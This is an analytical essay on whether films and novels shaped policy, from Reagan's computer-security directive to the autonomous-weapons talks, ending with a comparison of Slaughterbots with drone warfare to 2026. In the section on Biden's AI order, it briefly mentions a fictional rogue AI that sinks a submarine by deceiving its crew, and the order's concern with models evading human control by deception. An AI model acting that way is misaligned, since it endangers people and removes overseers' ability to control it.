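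Reagan's October diary entry shows that the film moved him, but that he then restated the policy he already had. It doesn't support the usual version of the story, repeated by Sean Lawson, a critic of cyber-doom scenarios, in which Reagan claimed in his diary that the film had helped to change his views. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was anti-nuclear propaganda, and planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing". George Shultz, the secretary of state, went on ABC straight after the broadcast to defend the government's policy. Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film validated his tough line towards Moscow.

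Reagan knew that nuclear war would be terrible before he saw the film. A briefing outline prepared for him in 1982, included in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, gave 80 million as the possible American death toll from a massive Soviet attack if the country had no civil defence. He had already announced his plan for a missile shield in March 1983. New American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that November, on schedule, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks about them.

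Reagan did become more conciliatory, starting with a speech in January 1984, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. A better-documented cause is the war scare of 1983, when Soviet leaders seem to have feared an American attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show Reagan weighing the intelligence on this and deciding that "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to meet the Soviet leaders in person.

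The best evidence that *The Day After* influenced Reagan comes from his memoirs, where he wrote that parts of a briefing that autumn on the plans for nuclear war resembled the film. The film may have made the briefing's figures easier for him to picture, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the briefing itself. The director, Nicholas Meyer, denies a more dramatic story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the president's later diplomacy.

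Supporters and opponents of Reagan's policy both expected *The Day After* to change public opinion. William Adams of George Washington University and his colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast, and found little change in their opinions. Viewers had been arguing about nuclear weapons for years, and most had already made up their minds. The survey in Massachusetts thirty years later, on *The Terminator* and killer robots, had a similar result.

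### *WarGames* and the directive on computer security (1983–1984)

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to the Reagan Library's list. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer at NORAD and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that at a White House meeting on 8 June about missiles and arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to cabinet members, generals and legislators, some of whom tried not to smile. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

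After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984. It set up a steering group of cabinet members under the national security adviser and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the "national manager" for the security of government communications and computers. Its opening warns that foreign nations already "extensively" used technology to break into such systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too, but doesn't mention teenagers.

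Officials had long worried about the security of computers and communications. In April 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned in a paper that anyone with the right skills could roam through a computer network once inside it. In 1972 a team testing a Defense Intelligence Agency system took control of it from a distant terminal. In 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists, President Ford ordered a plan to protect private communications with the NSA's help. The Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the NSA in January 1981. Reagan's directive replaced a Carter directive and continued programmes begun under it. Staff at the National Security Council were also pressing for a larger NSA role because they feared Soviet eavesdropping on American communications.

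On 13 June 1983, nine days after the screening, Reagan signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), on keeping communications working through a war. The film is unlikely to have prompted it, because such a policy takes far longer than nine days to prepare. The Washington Times (2018) linked *WarGames* to Reagan's support for missile defence through his fear of an accidental launch. The film may have strengthened that support, but he had announced the programme ten weeks before he saw it.

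The film's influence on the computer directive is more believable, because Reagan asked General Vessey a specific question and Vessey had to answer it. Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a former NSA employee who was the Pentagon's link with the agency. A president's interest can bring a subject from specialists to the cabinet, and in this case the specialists then wrote the policy they already wanted. Kaplan writes that no president or White House directive had previously discussed what came to be known as cyber warfare.

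Kaplan also explains why Vessey's answer fitted the film so well. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could dial into a NORAD computer, so they went to see Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software and sat on an NSA advisory board. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. The warning Ware had given in 1967, which annoyed the designers of the early internet, therefore reached the president through the film.

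The decision had mixed results. In June 1985 the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* called it a positive step. But many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency in charge of civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law making the National Bureau of Standards responsible for most of them. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. In 1997, the results of the exercise Eligible Receiver shocked officials. The film had brought the right problem to the president's attention early, but the attention faded before the problem was fixed.

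### *The Cobra Event* and Clinton's biodefence plans (1998)

In *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel by Richard Preston, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus on people in New York and Washington. The virus combines smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, and makes its victims chew off their own lips and fingers. Preston had already written a bestselling nonfiction book about Ebola. His preface told readers that the science was "real or based on what is possible", and he thanked more than a hundred experts, including Clinton administration officials. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* quotes an account of President Clinton's reaction to the novel.

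Clinton asked friends, cabinet members and Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, what they thought of the novel. He also took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, into the Oval Office and asked whether the plot was plausible. Time quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw as writing that Clinton called a meeting of scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" the novel. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) dates the meeting to 10 April and lists Hamre, the geneticist Craig Venter and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg among those present.

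According to the University of Pittsburgh, Lederberg is said to have advised Preston to replace the anthrax in his first version of the novel with a less plausible engineered germ. Lederberg was later among those who briefed the president, whom the novel had frightened. As with Ware and *WarGames*, an expert who advised the government had reportedly also helped with the story.

After the meeting, Clinton asked for about $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local authorities. By 1999 he was asking for $1.4 billion to defend against chemical and biological attacks, Eugene Russo reported in *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*.

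Others had already begun this work. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo in March 1995 drew worldwide attention to the danger, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. In June 1995, a presidential directive assigned federal agencies their roles in responding to a biological attack, according to Middlebury's *Change in Public Health Perceptions*. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote in a 1999 medical journal article, *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, that the work had begun almost five years earlier. He attributed it to Iraq's chemical weapons and apparent concealment of a biological programme, and to the Tokyo attack.

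The novel probably gave the programme more money and a faster start, because officials hold meetings about a subject the president keeps raising. But Clarke had reason to credit real events, while Preston's publisher had reason to credit the novel.

Critics thought the result was a bad ranking of threats. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quotes C. J. Peters, a leading virus expert at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on the imaginary virus: "No way in hell it would work." Aum had tried at least nine biological attacks, and all had failed. Peters guessed that Ebola and similar viruses killed about 6,000 people a year worldwide, or possibly ten times as many. Tuberculosis killed 3 million in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million. The magazine wanted the money spent on vaccines for common diseases. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, argues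 that by the end of Clinton's presidency people took it for granted that the threat was real, despite informed dissent inside and outside the administration.

The comparison of deaths does not settle the question, because it ranks threats by experience, a method that put al-Qaeda near the bottom before September 2001. The $300 million would probably not have gone to malaria anyway. But experience is still relevant. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) describes William Cohen, the defence secretary, insisting that the only question about a biological attack was when it would come. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people, and the new stockpile supplied antibiotics to those who might have been exposed. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that terrorists have since experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, but predicts that AI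 and synthetic biology will put engineered pathogens within their reach.

So the stockpile was useful in an attack that was smaller than the novel's and used an older germ. Whether it was worth the cost depends on how likely a large attack is, and the novel is no evidence of that.

### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order on AI (2023)

President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend in 2023, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a Russian submarine in the opening minutes by deceiving its crew. When Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

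Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already concerned, and the dates support this. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and the White House announced that it was developing an executive order. Unless Biden saw the film very early, staff must have begun work on the order before he saw it. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

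The order required companies to report safety tests of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also dealt with fake content, privacy, discrimination, jobs and the screening of synthetic DNA. Its definition of a dangerous model mentions evading human control by deception, which would fit the Entity. But AI researchers had worried about this for years, and most of the order concerned dangers that do not appear in the film.

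President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before anyone could learn much about whether it worked. Even if it had worked well, there would be little reason to credit the film, because nothing Reed said suggests that the film changed the order's terms.

### How the six cases compare

| Story | Noticed? | Changed a decision? | Improved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spies of the Kaiser* | Yes, by Edmonds at the War Office | Probably: its readers' reports became evidence | Mixed: a useful bureau with the wrong target |
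| *Red Alert* | Yes, by Schelling, then outside government | Probably not: the Cuban crisis explains the hotline | The hotline was a good decision, but owed the novel little |
| *The Day After* | Yes, by Reagan | No good evidence | Cannot be judged |
| *WarGames* | Yes, by Reagan | Probably: it sped up a policy that specialists wanted | Partly: a good warning, with a plan Congress cut back |
| *The Cobra Event* | Yes, by Clinton | Probably: more money, sooner | Disputed: useful in 2001, but aimed at an unlikely virus |
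| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes, by Biden | No good evidence | Cannot be judged |

Three of the six stories probably affected a decision. In all three, officials already had a proposal, and the story reached someone who could act on it. Edmonds wanted to expand his section, the NSA had allies with a policy, and Clarke had a programme that needed money. The stories mostly affected how quickly and on what scale the government acted, while the officials decided what it would do. Reagan took no new policy from *The Day After*, whose supporters wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons that he opposed. *AI 2027* seems to have reflected a worry about China that JD Vance already had, and *Slaughterbots* went to diplomats who could not agree on a treaty.

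A story linked to an official decision is not necessarily accurate. Officials who have a proposal ready are poor judges of a story that supports it, and Edmonds had a motive to believe in Le Queux's spies. Reagan got a better answer about *WarGames* because he asked whether the plot was possible, and Vessey put the question to someone who knew. Clinton asked as well, but some of his advice came from a scientist who had reportedly helped with the novel.

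The six cases also exaggerate how often stories matter. People remember them because a decision followed, so all six pass the first test and half pass the second. A fairer method would begin with everything an official read or watched and trace what, if anything, each item led to. The Reagan Library's list of screenings, which has 49 for 1983 alone, makes a rough version possible. It includes films that nobody credits with a policy. Two weeks before *WarGames*, Reagan watched *Octopussy*, in which a Soviet general plots to set off a nuclear bomb at an American air base. In October 1983 he watched *Never Say Never Again*, about stolen nuclear warheads. On 7 September 1984, ten days before he signed the computer directive, he watched *Red Dawn*, in which Soviet and Cuban troops invade Colorado.

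By that count, one screening in 49 led to a documented question and then to a directive. The true rate could be higher, since a president may absorb an idea from a film without mentioning it, or lower for officials who like films less than Reagan did. The list also leaves out stories that made an official dismiss a real danger, because a decision not to act seldom leads to a directive, a new bureau or a press story.

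## Whether killer-robot fiction helped or delayed the autonomous weapons talks

In all six famous cases, people started from a decision and looked back for a story. The campaign against autonomous weapons allows a better test because Charli Carpenter was studying it before anyone knew how the talks would go. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events over two years, and published the results in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

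Many scholars had claimed that popular culture affects world politics, but few had tested the claim by observing people make policy. Some argued that stories influence which subjects serious people can raise without embarrassment and what everyone pictures when those subjects come up. If so, *The Terminator* could delay a treaty without changing anyone's opinion of autonomous weapons.

### The years when disarmament groups stayed away

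By 2007 scientists were warning about weapons that would choose their own targets. Their argument was about law, though the press compared the weapons to ones in films. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, told reporters in 2008 that soldiers must be able to tell combatants from civilians, and that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to do so. Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which asked established disarmament groups for help.

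The groups turned the scientists down because, according to Carpenter's 2014 article in Good Authority, they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. In her 2016 study, she dates this reluctance to 2007–2010. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not start until April 2013, six years after the first warnings.

This is the best evidence that fiction delayed anything, but the length of the delay is uncertain. Several of the same groups were also working on the ban on cluster munitions, which came into force in 2010, and a small charity can run only a few campaigns at once. Fear of ridicule may have been one of several reasons for the delay.

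It's also unclear whether an earlier start would have produced a treaty. The first expert meeting in Geneva opened in May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, and an earlier campaign might have begun while Moscow and Washington were on better terms. The blinding-laser protocol dates from a period of better relations, but armies may never have wanted those lasers, whereas they already expected to need autonomy. A campaign that began in 2010 would probably have met the same objections.

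### One name for reporters, another for diplomats

Once the groups took up the issue, they treated the comparison with films as a problem to manage. Article 36, the first of them to call for a ban, conceded in an early statement that some people might dismiss military robots as "science fiction". Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, told Carpenter that his colleagues had learned from Tyrion Lannister, the *Game of Thrones* character who advises wearing an insult as armour. Garlasco's advice was to mention the films, then move on to the real world. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign stated in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator.

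The campaigners therefore used "killer robots" in press releases, because ordinary people would understand it. In reports and remarks to governments, they used "fully autonomous weapons" and argued from the legal principles of distinction and proportionality. Their logo showed gears and crosshairs, with no glowing red eyes.

The name "killer robots" has attracted attention since the early talks. In 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*. When the UN and the Red Cross appealed for new rules in August 2026, ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) put "killer robot" in the headline. Edwards (2026) also used the name in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, a *Newsweek* report on the November conference. That headline also shows how the name can make coverage less accurate.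 Edwards explains in the article that delegates would only consider that week whether to start negotiating a treaty and whether the result should be binding, but readers who saw only the headline would have thought a ban was up for a vote.

The campaigners' opponents also found fiction useful. At the 2014 meeting, the speakers who brought up science fiction, including Nils Melzer with his *Terminator 2* slide, were trying to make the campaigners look unserious. Disarmament groups had predicted this tactic before 2010.

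Carpenter also noticed that references to films and television made it easier for people on opposite sides to talk to each other. Diplomats and campaigners who cannot agree on a definition of autonomous weapons can still talk about films they have both seen. This may help a little in a forum that decides by consensus, though nobody has shown that it changed the wording of any text.

She found no convincing evidence that fiction had motivated the campaigners. But her interviewees had a reason to deny its influence, since critics were accusing them of Hollywood paranoia, and people may not know which of their childhood films still affect them. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, Paul Scharre asks more broadly whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Interviews can't answer that, but Sharkey's objection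 about civilians is a legal one, like most of the campaign's case, and would make sense to someone who had never seen a film.

### What surveys can show

Critics made a simpler accusation, that the phrase "killer robots" frightened the public into opposing a useful technology. Carpenter tested this in 2013 and reported the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She asked 1,000 Americans in a YouGov poll how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question described a campaign to ban the weapons, using "killer robots" for half the respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" for the rest.

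The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons in either case, nearly 40% of them strongly. With two groups of 500 and an answer that about 40% of people give, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500) ≈ 6 percentage points

so the survey rules out a large effect but could easily have missed one of three or four points. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make the issue easy to belittle. Carpenter answered that her test found little effect either way. That is true of the public, although the defenders of the weapons in Geneva evidently thought ridicule worth trying.

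Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly*. They summarised it in Good Authority as a reply to Ed Finn, who had written in *The New York Times* that stories about rogue machines lead to bad decisions about AI.

This study is probably a closer analysis of answers from the 2013 survey that reminded half the respondents of films they had seen, since the sample size and design match. Neither the reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the whole sample, but that result shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

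Young and Carpenter did find that people who watched a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and that the reminder made their opposition stronger. The survey did not assign anyone to watch films, so the fans' greater opposition could reflect some other trait, such as paying more attention to technology. There is better evidence for the reminder's effect, because the order of the questions varied by design. But fans were a small part of the sample, and they were split between the two question orders, so the groups being compared were even smaller.

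Young and Carpenter conclude that films about evil machines probably have little effect on foreign-policy attitudes. That is a reasonable reading for the general public, but it is less reassuring about governments, because they joke that the fans include Finn and themselves. People who choose to work on military robots may also be more likely than the average American to be fans, and a few dozen of them have more influence on the Geneva talks than a national sample does.

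Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. He concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the "public conscience". Campaigners cite the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes public conscience in cases no treaty covers.

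Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had described weapons that ran amok and slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he was testing how firm the opposition was, and that he suspected unfavourable scenarios would increase it. He conceded that he had used a convenience sample, although its answers without any scenario resembled those of her sample.

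Both seem to be right. Americans barely reacted to a frightening name or a reminder of a film, but they did react when told what the weapon would do. *Slaughterbots* makes claims of that second kind, about the drones' price, their numbers and who could buy them. The survey results on *The Terminator* therefore can't show that *Slaughterbots* had no effect on its viewers, and Carpenter's survey took place four years before the film came out.

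Experiments that expose people to whole stories do find effects. For *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments with dystopian fiction in the genre of *The Hunger Games*. People exposed to the stories were more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified. They did not lose trust in politics or faith that their own actions counted, as critics of gloomy fiction usually predict.

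This weakens the argument that killer-robot films delayed a treaty by making people feel doomed and therefore passive. It offers less support for the idea that the films helped. In many dystopian plots, rebels are right to fight a cruel government, and participants' views moved towards that moral. By analogy, *Slaughterbots* might make its viewers more willing to support a ban, but the experiments measured views of protest and violence, not arms control. They also do not show how long such a change lasts among officials who must defend a position for years.

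In a separate article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris mention Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave's evidence that Tom Clancy's novels influenced foreign policymaking under Reagan and the first President Bush. A story that hardly affects the public may still influence a few officials, so researchers also need to study the diplomacy itself.

### The films and the diplomatic calendar

Some killer-robot film or episode appeared shortly before nearly every important step in the talks.

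| Diplomatic step | Fiction at about that time | What else explains the step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014: first expert meeting | Remake of *RoboCop* (February 2014) | Parties had agreed to meet in November 2013, after a Human Rights Watch report and the campaign's launch |
| December 2016: parties decide to set up a formal group | *Black Mirror* episode about killer robot bees (October 2016) | Three years of informal meetings |
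| November 2017: the group's first session | *Slaughterbots*, shown during the session | The decision of the year before |
| December 2021: Sixth Review Conference opens no treaty negotiations | Sequel to *Slaughterbots* (November 2021) | Opposition from military powers under the consensus rule |
| December 2023: first General Assembly resolution on the weapons | *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI (July 2023) | Stalemate in Geneva and the war in Ukraine |
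| November 2026: Seventh Review Conference extends work on a text to 2028 | UNIDIR's workshops on invented battlefields (summer 2026) | American and Russian refusal to negotiate a binding treaty |

The middle column mostly shows how many killer-robot stories there are, and does not establish that fiction drove the talks. *Black Mirror* fits the timing of the formal group as well as *WarGames* fits the timing of Reagan's computer directive, but timing is the only evidence that *Black Mirror* influenced the group.

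*Slaughterbots* cannot have led to the formal group's creation, because the parties had created it eleven months before the film came out. They had meant it to meet in August 2017, but the UN cancelled the session because several governments had not paid their contributions. The evidence does not link any specific delay to *The Terminator*.

The early steps owe more to the campaign than to any film. Human Rights Watch published its report on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium in the spring of 2013. That November, France proposed the expert discussions while chairing the treaty's annual meeting. The issue reached the agenda seven months after the campaign's launch, which is fast for Geneva. The attention the campaign's name attracted may have helped, but so did campaigners' experience with landmines and cluster munitions, and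 a mandate that committed governments only to talk.

### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

Supporters also turned to the General Assembly, which does not require consensus. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second passed a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both but against a third in 2025. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the second and third votes explains this reversal far better than any film does.

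On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, as Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026).

Other counts of support are lower. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, told *Newsweek* that 130 countries favour a legally binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. During the November conference it published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The resolution was easy to support because it left the legal form of the instrument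 open. The totals also cover different groups of countries, since not every UN member belongs to the CCW. All the counts show that a large majority wants negotiations and a handful of states with big armies does not.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which supported a treaty, went into the conference proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Belgium warned that without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, governments would lose confidence in the CCW, whose most recent protocol dates from 2003.

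The conference kept Schialer's timetable but dropped the commitment to a treaty, leaving the experts to recommend a legal form after they draft the text. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called in 2023 for binding rules by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that governments had not acted on that call.

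This should not have surprised anyone, since Reuters had reported American and Russian opposition both at the experts' last session, in Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), and on the morning the conference opened, in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that the laws of war already cover the weapons, and cited its own 2024 paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

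In 2014, speakers in Geneva could still dismiss the campaign with a picture of a Terminator. By 2026, the countries that blocked a treaty were defending weapons they wanted to keep, and neither government argued that the danger was science fiction. If fiction once made the issue easy to laugh at, it no longer did by the time the most important decision came.

The war in Ukraine helps explain this. The daily use of small attack drones gave diplomats a better reason for urgency than any film could, but it gave armies a better reason to refuse limits. The invasion also ruined the relations between Russia and the West on which consensus depends.

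Public opinion was not the obstacle either. In a survey that Løvold cites, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty on AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey, so the exact figure may be less reliable, but an earlier Ipsos poll also found broad opposition to the weapons across 28 countries. With support already this high, a campaign film that raised it further would not have changed the outcome.

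### What would count as evidence of a film's effect

*Slaughterbots* differs from most arguments about autonomous weapons in its focus on the size, price and number of the drones, so its influence could be recognisable in a negotiated text. If a delegation had proposed a limit on small payloads after November 2017 and could show that the idea came from the film, that would be good evidence of influence. The definition that the experts adopted in September 2026 has no limit on weight or number. The demand to prohibit weapons that target people did gain ground, but the ICRC adopted it in May 2021, six months before the film-makers borrowed it for their sequel.

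Another possible sign of the film's influence is the number of governments calling for a ban. By the campaign's own count, there were 19 at the end of 2016, 22 when the formal group first met in November 2017, 26 by April 2018 and 30 by the middle of 2020. Four governments joined in the five months after *Slaughterbots* and another four in the following two years. The early increase could be a brief effect of the film, or it could reflect the group's next meeting that April, since delegations announce positions when they meet. China, one of the first four, supported a ban only on using the weapons and not on developing them, which looks more like a calculation than a response to the eight-minute film.

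Testimony from a retired American or Russian negotiator that the film had moved a minister, or made one more suspicious of campaigners, would be better evidence of its effect than any number of views. So would the instructions that foreign ministries send to their delegations, which governments may release decades from now. The equivalent evidence that fiction caused delay would be the minutes of the disarmament groups from 2007 to 2010. Carpenter's finding would be much stronger if the minutes show that staff rejected the issue because of *The Terminator* when they had money and people to spare, and weaker if they show that everyone was working on cluster munitions.

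Researchers would also have to ask which weapons people have in mind. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), an interview study of young adults, separates what people can imagine from what they think is likely. Most of the surveys on killer robots measured neither, asking instead whether people approved of the weapons. A film can change which weapon people picture without changing whether they approve. Two diplomats could give the same survey answer but want different treaties because one pictures a walking robot and the other a palm-sized drone.

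Researchers could collect this evidence during the next two years of drafting. They could record each delegation's position before the first session of 2027, then see whether delegations whose members attend workshops on invented scenarios change their positions more than the others do. Delegates who volunteer for such workshops may already be more open to compromise, so the organisers would have to offer the places by lot.

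## What the stories got right, what they left out, and whether they drew attention away

It may never be clear how *Slaughterbots* affected the delegations in Geneva, but its drones can be compared with the ones armies have used since 2017. The film gave no date for its massacres, so features it showed that have not appeared yet still could. Paul Scharre's objections to the film were mostly about what governments and terrorists would do, and nine years of fighting have tested several of those objections.

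### The film's drones and the real ones

| Feature | *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a palm, carries a few grams of explosive | Mostly larger quadcopters with heavier charges, though fist-sized airframes have reached the front in Ukraine |
| Price | $25 million buys enough to kill half a city | About $500 for a common attack drone |
| Face recognition | Finds chosen individuals | Software recognises kinds of object, such as vehicles |
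| Swarming | Thousands act together | Hundreds fly at once, but seldom cooperate |
| Human decision | None after launch | Usually a pilot, with a few reported exceptions |
| Terrorists | Unknown attackers kill senators and students | Armed groups fly a few piloted drones at a time |
| Civilians | The main victims | Russian pilots have hunted them in Kherson |
| Defences | Nothing works | Nets, guns, jammers and interceptors stop many drones |

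The film came closest on price. The $25 million in the executive's sales pitch would buy 50,000 of the quadcopters that pilots in Ukraine fly through video headsets, at $500 each. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of such drones fail to reach their targets. That would leave 10,000 to 20,000 hits. But every flight needs a pilot, and that many hits would take months of fighting, whereas the film's attacks take minutes.

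Armies have also learned to launch drones in large numbers without making them cooperate. According to Ukraine's air force, Russia sent 810 long-range drones and decoys in a single night in September 2025. Most drones of this type fly themselves to coordinates that people chose beforehand, so an attacker needs fewer pilots, as Stuart Russell predicted, even without software that selects victims. The air force said it stopped 747 of them, or 92%. Ukraine used a national air defence network to do this, and the drones were much bigger and noisier than the film's.

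The real operation most like the film's surprise attacks took place in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because the army is short of soldiers. Robot attacks on the ground have been smaller still. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported that Russian drones defeated the 28 robots, but expected the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

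### Drones that chose their own targets

Three reports describe drones attacking without a human decision, but all three are open to doubt. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had used drones a year earlier to pursue retreating soldiers. The panel listed the Turkish Kargu-2 among weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the command.

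The second report is about a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a *New Scientist* article in which drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. A Ukrainian account, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, and that people later found wrecked equipment and dead soldiers there.

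Bodies found in an area under constant fire do not prove which weapon killed them. The date is also vague. The Ukrainian account places the test about two years ago, during a counter-offensive, but Ukraine's counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he wants to change Ukraine's rules, which prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at that stage.

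In August 2026, Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. The software shows that the drone could have found a target by itself. It is harder to tell from wreckage whether an operator had already picked the target, and the investigators belong to a country at war with Russia.

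Together these reports make it likely that machines have killed people without a human choosing the victims, though outsiders cannot confirm any case. Such attacks are still unusual. In most drones that use AI, the pilot picks a target and software takes over for the last few hundred metres, so that the attack succeeds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone would probably not count as autonomous under the definition that the experts in Geneva adopted, because a person has already selected the target.

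### How the film and Scharre scored

*Slaughterbots* was right that small, cheap drones would kill people in large numbers and that attackers would turn them on civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region, which had killed nearly 150 people, were crimes against humanity. But the killers were a state's soldiers, who could see their victims on a screen. Scharre worried in 2020 that autonomous weapons would remove the chance that a soldier would refuse to fire, yet in Kherson enough soldiers were willing to fire. A rule requiring a human decision would not have protected these civilians from attacks that the ordinary laws of war already forbade.

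So far, the film has been wrong about face recognition and about swarms in the hands of unknown attackers. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli watchtowers on 7 October 2023, and in August 2025 an armed group in Colombia used a drone against a police helicopter, killing 13 officers. These attacks needed a few drones and some skill, and are much closer to Scharre's prediction that terrorists would adapt hobby drones than to the film.

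Scharre's objection about mass production has held up worst, because governments have now built millions of drones, the stockpile that worried Russell and his colleagues. But they built them to kill soldiers one or two at a time, so the objection still holds if its main point was about "weapons of mass destruction".

Scharre was mostly right about defences. Ukraine has hung nets over roads near the front, similar to the chicken wire he recommended. But both armies have found ways round jamming, using software or drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Nicholas Weaver had predicted that jammers would fail against drones with no radio link. The defences are also in places where people expect an attack. No city in peacetime has nets over its streets, so defences remain untested against a surprise attack like the film's.

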